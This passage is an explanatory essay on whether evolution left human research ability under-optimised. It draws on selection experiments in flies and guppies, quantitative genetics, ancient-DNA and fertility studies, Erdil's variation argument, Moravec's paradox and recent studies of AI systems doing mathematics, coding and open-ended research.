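The theory doesn't fully explain these experiments, because learning also improved when Mery and Kawecki kept the right fruit the same in every generation, where a fixed preference should have been enough. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, argue that treating behaviour as either learned or innate ignores how the two affect each other's evolution. When a population enters a new environment, p is low because its inherited preferences suit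 the old one, so selection can favour learning until those preferences have evolved to suit the new one.

### Did the flies become better at learning in general?

The selected flies also learned better with apple and tomato, which their ancestors had not encountered in the experiment, and when trained with a sugar reward. When Mery and colleagues later trained the flies to associate a smell with an electric shock, the selected flies learned faster and had better long-lasting memory than the controls. This supports the general-learning view, because selection for one useful association improved the learning of others. However, the populations that improved most in one form of long-lasting memory tended to improve less in another.

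Selection can also make learning more specialised. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, paired quinine with either a colour or a smell and varied how reliable each pairing was. After 40 generations, flies had become better at learning from the reliable kind of cue and worse at learning from the unreliable kind, as Tooby's law predicts. These results are compatible with those of the fruit and shock experiments, because both of those relied on smell or taste. Selection there may have improved many kinds of learning that use smell or taste without improving learning about colours.

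The kinds of cue that were reliable in the past matter for human research. Our ancestors had no written symbols to learn from, but trackers learned from marks on the ground that did not resemble an animal's smell or sound. A species that has learned from many kinds of evidence should be less specialised than a fly whose ancestors could rely only on smell.

Selection does not always improve learning. In the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, researchers bred only from females that remembered which background colour had come with food for their young. All four selected populations improved within ten generations, according to *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*. But in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tried and failed over ten generations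 to breed fruit flies that would follow a smell they had learned to associate with sugar. The selected flies chose correctly 52.2 per cent of the time at generation 4 and 52.1 at generation 10.

With scores so close to chance, most of the flies that passed probably did so by luck rather than by learning well. Genetic differences also accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in learning scores, compared with 61 per cent of the variation in whether a fly climbed out of the starting chamber. A fly had to climb before it could choose, and selection changed climbing but not learning. The experiment therefore had a small objective mismatch of its own, because Hamlin and colleagues wanted better learners but their maze selected for another trait that affected the score.

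### Larger brains in guppies

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for brain size instead of learning ability. They used three separate pairs of populations, selecting for large brains relative to body size in one of each pair and for small brains in the other. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 per cent. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females at a learning task involving number, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. They also grew more slowly when young, as do human children, who also have large brains.

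The evidence that larger brains improve learning is weaker than the evidence for their costs. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the link with learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their original interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), by Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, then found that large-brained males learned the route through a maze faster. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. But a later study, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, tested 96 females on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how they learned.

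The guppy experiments are weaker evidence of unused capacity than the fly experiments. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* notes that the rapid change in brain size suggests wild populations already had the necessary genetic variation. But the large-brained fish were compared with fish bred for small brains, so some of the difference in learning may be a loss in the small-brained fish rather than a gain over wild guppies. A bigger brain also doesn't necessarily use a better learning algorithm.

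In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who studies the drawbacks of large brains, was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice. Large brains may have had different drawbacks for humans. Still, the experiments make it less surprising that selection would leave some potential for better learning unused, since having fewer offspring or weaker larvae can cancel the benefit.

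### Learning for a lifetime and learning for research

Even if ancestral problems rewarded a good learning algorithm, it doesn't follow that research rewards the same one. Foragers had to learn quickly from a few risky trials and use what they learned within several decades. Researchers can study millions of observations that other people recorded, and a result can be useful long after its discoverer dies.

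*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* argues that selection can adjust how fast animals learn, how long they remember and how much they explore, without changing the basic mechanism. The speed of learning shows why the best setting for a forager may be a poor one for research. A simple learner updates an estimate after each observation:

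new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate).

If a is 0.5, each observation halves the error, and 3 per cent of the initial error remains after five observations. If a is 0.01, 95 per cent remains after five, and it takes about 300 to reduce the error to 5 per cent. An animal that gets five chances to learn which berries are safe needs the higher value of a.

But observations are noisy, and the fast learner never stops reacting to the latest one. After many observations, the variance of its estimate settles at

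a ÷ (2 − a) × the variance of one observation.

That is one-third when a is 0.5, but about one two-hundredth when a is 0.01. With a million records, the slow learner is far more accurate. A learner could start fast and slow down as evidence accumulates, which works well if the truth doesn't change but badly if food moves or friends become enemies. Research usually concerns regularities that outlast a human life, while much of what a forager learned could go out of date.

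The brain learns at more than one speed. People can remember a single frightening event for years, and they pick up grammar gradually from thousands of sentences. So the mismatch may be less a lack of slow learning than a limit on how much evidence slow learning can use. Nobody can read a million papers, and natural selection did not favor brains that could, because our ancestors had nothing to read.

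The consequences of mistakes also differ. *Origins of Knowledge* recounts that rats readily learn to avoid a taste that preceded sickness, but not a light or sound that did. With this prior, a rat can learn to avoid a poison without eating it repeatedly. The same prior would delay the right answer in a toxicology laboratory, where the cause might be an odourless gas. A researcher can also reasonably test a hypothesis that is probably wrong if the test takes little time and money, whereas a forager who tested every mushroom would eventually eat a deadly one.

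Other features of a good forager's learning also help in research. Learning from a few examples is valuable when experiments are slow or expensive, as in medicine or particle physics. Sutskever's argument that people learn mathematics from little data suggests that this ability helps in mathematics too. Curiosity, learning from other people, noticing which sources are reliable and applying old solutions to new problems are as useful in research as in foraging. These abilities matter most at the start of a new field, when there is little data and nobody knows which method will work.

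Human brains are less suited to research in mature fields with large datasets, and in mathematics where a computer can easily check each attempt. A learner in these fields can safely make millions of mistakes, and benefits most from exact memory and slow, accurate updating. Human brains could not have evolved under such conditions, because none of our ancestors could have lived long enough, or found enough food, to make millions of attempts at one problem.

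## How closely was research ability tied to reproductive success?

Selection for one ability can improve another, as it did when Mery and Kawecki's flies became better at learning from electric shocks. How much research ability improved this way depends on how much its genes overlapped with those for abilities that helped our ancestors raise children, and how strongly selection acted on those abilities.

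### How selection on one trait changes another

Animal breeders have to predict side effects of this kind, because cows bred for milk may also change in size or temper. Their calculation uses heritability, the share of a trait's variation within one population that comes from genetic differences whose effects add together. These effects pass predictably from parents to offspring. Heritability runs from 0 to 1 and depends on circumstances. If every child had the same schooling, the heritability of exam marks would rise, because differences in schooling would no longer contribute to the variation in marks.

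Suppose a breeder chooses parents who are on average i standard deviations above the mean in some trait. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average for a trait like height.) The offspring will exceed the old mean by

i × h² standard deviations,

where h² is the heritability. If h² is 0.25, parents who are one standard deviation above the mean have offspring a quarter of a standard deviation above it. The rest of the parents' advantage came from their surroundings, from luck and from combinations of genes that break up in the next generation.

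Now let the breeder select on trait X and ignore trait Y. If r is the genetic correlation between them, Y changes by

i × h_X × r × h_Y standard deviations.

Here h_X, the square root of X's heritability, measures how well an animal's X reveals its genes for X. The correlation r measures how far those genes also favour Y, and h_Y how far genes for Y show up in Y itself. Equally strong selection on Y would have changed it by i × h_Y², so

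indirect response ÷ direct response = r × h_X ÷ h_Y.

As an invented example, let X be skill at foraging, with a heritability of 0.25, and let Y be research ability, with a heritability of 0.64. If r is 0.5, the ratio is

0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.31.

Selection on foraging would then improve research ability 31 per cent as fast as equally strong selection on research itself.

The 31 per cent is the relative speed at which selection improves research ability, not how good the brain is at research compared with how good it could have been. At that speed, selection needs a little over three generations to do the work of one. Over the thousands of generations available to human ancestors, that delay alone would hardly matter. Where the improvement stops matters more, and the formula can't predict that because the correlation r doesn't stay at 0.5. Variants that help with both foraging and research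 spread until everyone has them, after which they no longer contribute to differences between people. The variants that still differ will tend to be those that help one ability and harm the other. The correlation therefore falls, perhaps below zero, and research ability stops rising when the brain reaches the design that is best for foraging.

The formula also covers only the variants already present in a population, so it works for a few generations of breeding and becomes unreliable once new mutations matter. Its units, standard deviations, measure differences between people and can't be converted into computing efficiency. Someone one standard deviation above average at research might learn from half as many examples, or might enjoy the work more and do it for longer, and nobody knows how many floating-point operations either difference would save.

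### How large could the correlation be?

No one can measure the genetic correlation between research ability and fitness in the Pleistocene. The nearest available figures are for mental traits in living people. The review *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* gives a genetic correlation of more than 0.70 between general cognitive ability and years of education. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure, 0.26, for brain volume and years of education.

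With the heritabilities from the foraging example, a correlation of 0.7 gives an indirect response 44 per cent as large as the direct one, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 16 per cent. So if selection favoured general cognitive ability, it probably also improved the aptitudes that schools reward by a good deal, but if it favoured big brains for some other reason, those aptitudes probably improved much less. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring research ability from fossil skulls.

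Selection acted on fitness, so it could have raised research ability through general ability only if general ability was correlated with both. If research ability shared genes with fitness only through general ability, the correlation between research ability and fitness would be the product of those two correlations. With a correlation of 0.7 between general ability and research ability, and an invented 0.3 between general ability and fitness, it would be 0.21. The opposing view, that selection for general learning produced good researchers, depends on both correlations being fairly large.

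Genetic correlations can also be misleadingly high. If people who do well at school tend to marry tall people, their children will inherit variants for both, and the two traits will appear genetically correlated even if no gene affects both. Comparing siblings removes much of this effect because they share parents, and it gives smaller estimates for both schooling and cognitive ability than comparing unrelated people does.

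Educational attainment is an imperfect measure of research ability. *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment* reports that its heritability is 0.41 to 0.47 and divides the genetic contribution into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part that includes grit, curiosity and emotional control. Researchers need those qualities too, but so does almost anyone who stays in school.

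Harmful mutations are the best reason to expect at least some positive correlation between fitness and research ability. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study by Ganna and colleagues of very rare mutations in 14,133 people from Sweden, Estonia and Finland. The study focused on highly conserved genes, which have changed little because selection usually removes alterations to them. Each mutation that disrupted or damaged such a gene was associated with about three months less education. The difference was more than twice as large for conserved genes that are especially active in the brain.

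Selection has therefore protected genes on which learning depends, but it may not have favoured the variants that distinguish an excellent mathematician from a competent one. A broken gene can harm foraging, friendship and algebra together, while a variant that makes long proofs slightly easier may have no effect on foraging or friendship. The correlation between research ability and reproductive success could be high among people with damaging mutations and close to zero among everyone else.

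### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Geneticists can also look for selection directly by testing whether variants associated with mental abilities became more common over time. They first run a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of many thousands of people and estimates how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. They then add up the variants a person carries, weighting each by its estimated effect, to get a polygenic score. Researchers can calculate this score for people who died 8,000 years ago as well as for people alive today.

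Akbari's team posted a first version of their study in 2024 and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026. They used DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the neighbouring Near East, covering 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when someone lived helped predict the variant's frequency, after allowing for how closely that person was related to everyone else in the sample.

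The correction for ancestry is essential because people moved and mixed so much. Akbari and colleagues estimate that consistent selection in one direction accounts for only about 2 per cent of the changes in variant frequency over the period. A simple calculation without the correction found a trend in the polygenic score for height that had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸ of arising by chance. After the correction, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

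Three scores related to mental ability and its rewards still showed a trend after the correction. Over ten thousand years, the average score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), the score for years of schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. For comparison, the score for body fat fell by 1.04. Most of the rise in the three scores happened more than about 2,000 years ago.

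These changes sound large, but they took a very long time. If a generation lasts 28 years, ten thousand years is about 357 generations, so the intelligence score rose by

0.74 ÷ 357 ≈ 0.002 standard deviations per generation.

The change in an average score from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the score and people's relative number of surviving children. One would therefore expect a change of 0.002 if a person one standard deviation above average had about 0.2 per cent more surviving children than average. The link between fitness and the underlying ability was probably stronger than this, since a polygenic score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait. The link may also have varied over time, which the average would not show.

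Selection may not have acted on mental ability at all. The variants that raised the three scores overlap heavily with those that lowered the scores for traits related to type 2 diabetes. Selection might have favoured a different metabolism once people began to farm, and changed the intelligence score as a by-product. In that case, the formula above applies with diabetes as trait X. Splitting schooling into its cognitive and non-cognitive parts didn't help to identify which trait was selected, because both parts showed selection and the difference between them was not significant. Brain volume showed no trend.

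Akbari and colleagues worried that some hidden effect of ancestry remained, so they checked the schooling result in two ways. First, they repeated the analysis with effect sizes that other researchers had measured in East Asia, where the ancestry patterns that might distort a European study are absent, and found the same trend. Second, they used family studies. Parents' genes can influence a child's schooling even when the child doesn't inherit them, because they affect how the parents behave, and family studies separate this influence from the effect of the child's own genes. The score based only on people's own genes still rose in all three of the team's tests, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.029. These are weak results from small samples, but they agree with the main result.

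A larger difficulty is interpreting the scores of people who couldn't read. Researchers calibrated the scores on people in industrial societies, and years of schooling did not exist as a trait for most of the period. A variant that now keeps a teenager in school might once have made someone more patient, healthier, or more obedient. Akbari and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of selection on the exact traits named.

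The study's ancient samples are also too recent to settle how the human brain came to be good at learning, because human brains had reached their modern size long before. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, one of the study's leaders, calls the period from 1 to 2 million years ago the most important in human evolution and accepts that ancient DNA can't reach that far back.

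### Schooling and family size in the last century

Genealogical records allow a more precise measurement for recent generations because researchers can count people's children. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, did this for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women one standard deviation above average on the schooling score had 0.084 fewer children than the female average of 2.84 (about 3 per cent), and men had 0.054 fewer than the male average of 2.73 (about 2 per cent).

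A parent passes on half of his or her genes, so the mothers' contribution to the change in the average score is

(−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84 = −0.015 standard deviations per generation,

and the fathers' contribution, by the same method, is −0.010. People with high scores also had their children later, which slows the spread of their variants a little more. After allowing for this, Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade.

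The association with family size was more than ten times as strong as the average over the previous ten thousand years, and in the opposite direction. At 0.010 a decade, Icelanders would take about 600 years to lose the equivalent of the whole ancient rise in the schooling score. This comparison is rough, because the two teams built their scores from different data.

The fall comes almost entirely from early births. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the correlation between score and family size disappeared. Education explains only part of why people with higher scores had children later. Among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores still had fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards, which would affect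 when a woman had her first child whether or not she was studying.

The score accounts for only 3.74 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' schooling. If all genetic influences together account for 30 per cent, and the unmeasured ones affect family size in the same way, the full genetic component would be falling faster by a factor of

√(30 ÷ 3.74) ≈ 2.8,

or 0.028 standard deviations a decade. On the same assumptions, the effect on IQ would be a loss of 0.3 points a decade. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade between 1932 and 1978, according to a meta-analysis that Kong and colleagues cite, so environmental changes were ten times as large. Test scores can therefore improve while the variants associated with them become rarer.

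The makeup of a sample can distort such estimates. Icelanders with higher schooling scores live longer, so the oldest people in the sample had unusually high scores for their generation, which exaggerated the decline. Kong and colleagues first found a fall of 0.018 a decade, but 0.012 when they included only people born since 1940. In Britain, sampling bias led to effects being underestimated. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, used UK Biobank, whose volunteers are not typical of the population. Weighting the volunteers to resemble the population made the estimated effects 48 per cent larger on average.

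Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested 33 polygenic scores on 409,629 people and found that scores predicting more education and higher earnings were associated with having fewer children, in both the volunteers' generation and their parents'. The association was concentrated among people with low incomes, little education or no partner. It reversed among older parents and when the researchers compared women who had their first child at the same age.

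They explain this pattern with an economic theory of fertility. Higher earnings make children more affordable, but they also mean a parent loses more income by spending time on childcare. The lost income matters more for single parents and people on low incomes, so those among them who could earn more have fewer children. At higher incomes the two effects roughly cancel out. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024), by Hugh-Jones and Tobias Edwards, again found selection against variants linked to more schooling. The theory predicts that this selection is stronger among parents who are poor, unmarried, younger or less educated, but the paper found this only for poor and unmarried parents.

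The American effect is small in practical terms. Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016) reports the economist Jonathan Beauchamp's estimate that selection removes between one and six weeks of schooling per generation. By comparison, Americans' schooling rose by 6.2 years over 75 years. Selection also does not seem to be specific to mental traits. Stewart-Williams, in *Natural Selection in Modern Humans*, reports that the American study found effects of similar size for health, and that the effect for self-rated health was larger than those for education and cognitive performance.

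The relation between education and fertility can differ between the sexes, even within one country. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) looked at education itself instead of polygenic scores. Among Estonians born between 1925 and 1977, women with only primary education had the most children, on average 0.4 more than women with higher education. Among men born since the 1950s, those with higher education generally had the most. The register links a father to a child only if the mother names him, and it may miss poorly educated fathers more often, so the pattern for men may be exaggerated.

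None of this measures selection on research ability. The Icelandic records put everyone with any university degree in the same category, so a new graduate counts the same as a professor of mathematics. Researchers' families are too small a part of these samples to affect the results. The modern studies do show that the connection between school-related aptitudes and fitness depends on contraception, wages and the age at which people marry. The ancient trend had the opposite sign, so the connection wasn't stable even over the past ten thousand years. If it was also unstable in earlier periods, selection would have pushed research ability up at some times and down at others, and its total effect would be much smaller than its strength at any one time suggests.

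### Do large differences between people mean weak selection?

Erdil tries to infer the strength of past selection from how much people differ now. Genetic variants with a steady advantage end up in everyone, so an ability under long selection should vary little. Erdil would not expect genetic differences to give one person a metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one person ten times as productive at mathematical research. He proposes treating a wider gap between typical people and the best, given equal training time, as a rough sign that selection has shaped an ability less. By this test, selection has optimised seeing and moving heavily and research ability very little.

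Erdil uses the idea mainly to forecast which tasks AI will take over first, and calls it one signal among many. He also thinks it explains why people misjudge how hard tasks are. He believes that controlling one's muscles is harder than language, and language harder than chess, but people suppose the reverse because they rate a task as easy if nearly everyone does it about equally well.

Traits that selection has certainly favoured, such as the number of offspring, provide the clearest test. In *Comparing evolvability and variability of quantitative traits* (1992), the geneticist David Houle found more genetic variation in traits closely related to fitness than in body measurements. He measured the variation as a percentage of a trait's average instead of as a share of its total variation. His results challenged the view, often held by biologists, that the low heritability of fitness-related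 traits in many species was a sign that selection had used up the genetic variation.

An invented example shows how both measures can be right. Suppose wing length in some insect averages 100 units, with a genetic standard deviation of 2 and a total standard deviation of 3. Its heritability is 2² ÷ 3² = 0.44, and its genetic standard deviation is 2 per cent of the average. Suppose the insect also lays 100 eggs on average, with a genetic standard deviation of 12 and a total of 40. The heritability of egg number is only 12² ÷ 40² = 0.09, but its genetic standard deviation is 12 per cent of the average, six times the figure for wings. Egg number has the lower heritability, despite varying more genetically, because food, weather and accidents cause most of its total variation.

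Houle's result is hard to reconcile with Erdil's rule, since the traits that selection acts on most show large proportional differences. This is probably because the number of offspring an animal has depends on nearly everything about it. Mutations in thousands of genes can reduce that number, and new ones appear as fast as selection removes old ones. Research ability also depends on many parts of the brain working well, so it could vary widely for the same reason, however strongly selection acted on it in the past.

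The large number of genes involved creates a second problem. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the trends in the intelligence, income and schooling scores ceased to be significant. When so many variants each have a small effect, selection can change the average of a trait while leaving nearly all the variation in place. Imagine a trait that depends equally on 10,000 independent variants, each carried on half of all chromosomes. If each copy adds an amount a, the standard deviation of the trait is

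a × √(10,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 71a.

Raising the average by 0.74 standard deviations, as in the ancient intelligence score, means adding about 52a. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, so each variant's frequency has to rise by only

52 ÷ (2 × 10,000) = 0.0026,

from 50 per cent to 50.26 per cent. The variation in the trait would fall by less than one part in 10,000. A geneticist who looked only at how much people differ could not tell that selection had happened.

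The other part of Erdil's argument is that productivity in research varies enormously. The physicist William Shockley offered an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), after counting the publications and patents of scientists. He supposed that producing a paper takes several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, writing it up and responding to criticism, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight such things will produce

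1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much. A tenfold difference requires an advantage of only a third on each.

Few people are above average at everything, so this overstates the effect. Suppose instead that the eight abilities are independent, and that someone one standard deviation above the median on any of them is 1.5 times as good as the median person. A person two standard deviations above the median in total output, roughly one in 44, then produces

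1.5^(2 × √8) ≈ 10

times as much as the median. On any single ability, the person at the same rank is only 1.5² = 2.25 times as good as the median. Under Shockley's account, then, a tenfold gap in output can come from gaps of about twofold in the abilities behind it. That is still wider than anyone would expect for metabolism, so multiplication weakens Erdil's comparison without removing it. But several of the abilities on Shockley's list have little to do with learning mathematics, and a scientist's output also depends on colleagues, equipment and luck.

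Early differences in ability predict later output, so luck can't be the whole explanation. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have followed several thousand people who did exceptionally well on tests of mathematical or verbal reasoning, most of them at about 13. Even among those in the top 1 per cent for their age, the ones with higher mathematical scores were more likely as adults to earn doctorates in science, publish scientific papers and hold patents. Differences in early test scores therefore help predict research ability even far above the level that most research jobs might seem to require.

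Their results fit Erdil's claim that the best researchers differ substantially from the typical one, but not necessarily his explanation. Erdil's test requires people with equal training, but children who score very highly at 13 have often read more mathematics than their peers and may go on to better universities. The follow-up also can't show whether someone learns from fewer examples or seeks out more of them.

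Erdil's rule is more useful for comparing closely related abilities than for measuring the mismatch itself. It can also miss a weakness that everyone shares. If no human can keep more than a few unfamiliar conditions in mind at once, people will differ little in this ability, and the rule will wrongly imply that selection has brought it close to the best possible level.

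## What do AI systems trained on mathematics and code show?

Erdil's predictions about which tasks AI would take over first can now be checked against what has happened since. The results help test the premise that natural selection did little to improve research ability. If that premise is true, engineers should find research one of the easier human abilities to match.

### Moravec's paradox

The idea is older than Erdil's version. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Writers on AI call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution, arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, while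 abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On his account, people find reasoning hard because they are new to it, not because it is especially hard in itself.

Erdil thinks an ability's age alone cannot explain why it is hard to reproduce. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that an ability is hard to reproduce if it is both old and valuable to fitness, as seeing and moving are. Communication is old but was under little selection pressure, because an animal that communicates well gains little when the rest of its species communicates badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have refined it much.

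This assumes that selection still had better designs to find. If evolution had reached the best possible eye quickly, another hundred million years would not have improved it. Erdil takes AI's poor performance at some evolutionarily old tasks as a sign that evolution kept making animals better at them, though he doesn't consider this decisive.

His forecast also depends on data, because a system with a worse learning algorithm can make up for it by training on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research) relatively early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management. He expected it to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later, because that work demands dexterity. The only obstacle he saw for research was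 a shortage of good training data, which he thought developers could probably overcome by paying people to produce more and generating some with computers.

### Narayanan's objections

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks. Suppose there are 400, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for computers. Then a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for computers. But if someone drops the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other.

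Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox looks true because AI researchers leave out tasks that are too easy or too hard. Measuring the brightness of an image is too easy to interest anyone, while neither people nor computers have managed to predict hit songs or read undeciphered scripts.

The objection is stronger against the popular version than against Erdil's. Erdil bases his predictions on evolutionary history and explicitly rejects the view that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. He also listed jobs in the wider economy before the results were known. But he chose which jobs to list, and chatbots could write fluent prose and usable code by December 2024, so part of his forecast described something that had already begun.

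Narayanan also objects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs work in closed domains like chess, where someone can write down all the rules, but fail in open ones like law or scientific research. Reasoning in an open domain takes common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI. Narayanan speculates that nobody can learn to reason without the abilities that animal brains acquired over hundreds of millions of years.

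If he is right, algebra's recent origin is a poor guide to how much selection contributed to it. Selection for perception and action would also have improved the abilities that research relies on, much as Pinker's account of reasoning by analogy implies, so the mismatch would be smaller.

Narayanan suggests that AI is limited by feedback and knowledge, which have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and learn each result immediately, but a program that wrote millions of legal arguments couldn't immediately find out which were good.

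Computer vision helps to distinguish his explanation from Erdil's. Vision is old and valuable to fitness, so by Erdil's conditions it should be among the hardest abilities to reproduce. Yet object recognition improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. Erdil can fairly reply that computers had been multiplying ten-digit numbers since the 1950s, and that naming the objects in a photograph is a small part of vision. But computers also learned to recognise objects well before they could do research mathematics, which should be among the easiest abilities by Erdil's conditions. The number of photographs available for training predicts that order better than evolutionary history does.

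### Problems with answers a computer can check

Erdil's forecast has been most accurate on closed problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43.

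The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can explain only a little of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the first system failed every one of them, it still solved only

5 ÷ 58 ≈ 9 per cent

of the sound ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of AI progress since 2023 with a straight-line trend, and finds strong evidence that three of them sped up, including an index of mathematics tests. These three were best fitted by one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for all other models. The reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

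AI systems have also improved quickly at software tasks. CORE-Bench gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. By November 2026 the evaluation group METR was having trouble keeping up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

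Success on these tests is consistent with both explanations. Mathematics and programming are recent and had no direct effect on fitness, as Erdil's account requires. Their answers are also the easiest for a computer to check, so developers can train a system on huge numbers of attempts.

### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research is a better test because it is as recent as algebra but much harder to mark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's usual data. Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent that could write code, rent graphics chips and search the web, had six days and $3,000 of model usage for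 each question. The researchers who had written the two original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

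The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into trouble. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining time arguing that no good detector existed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When reviewers criticised a draft, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed the claim, and they never started again.

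A second run of the table question used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. It went wrong in most of the same ways, except that this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. It improved on the first run by finding a real dataset to work with.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest public model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do this kind of work. Newer models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, including Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

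Even so, the pattern doesn't fit Erdil's rule well. Judging whether an idea deserves another month of work is as recent a task as debugging a server. Researchers probably differ more in judgement than in debugging, so by his rule judgement should have been easier to automate. The shortage of data that he mentioned explains the result better, because software comes with tests that pass or fail, while few researchers record how they decided to give up on a project.

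That shortage may not last. A copy of the model given only the finished paper rejected every draft and identified many of the faults the human experts later found. If its verdicts are reliable, developers could use them as feedback in training. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether this reviewer distinguishes good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

### What the companies report

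The two leading developers published their own measurements in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents now ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

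Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, the part of research where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

Anthropic used its own models to rate its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

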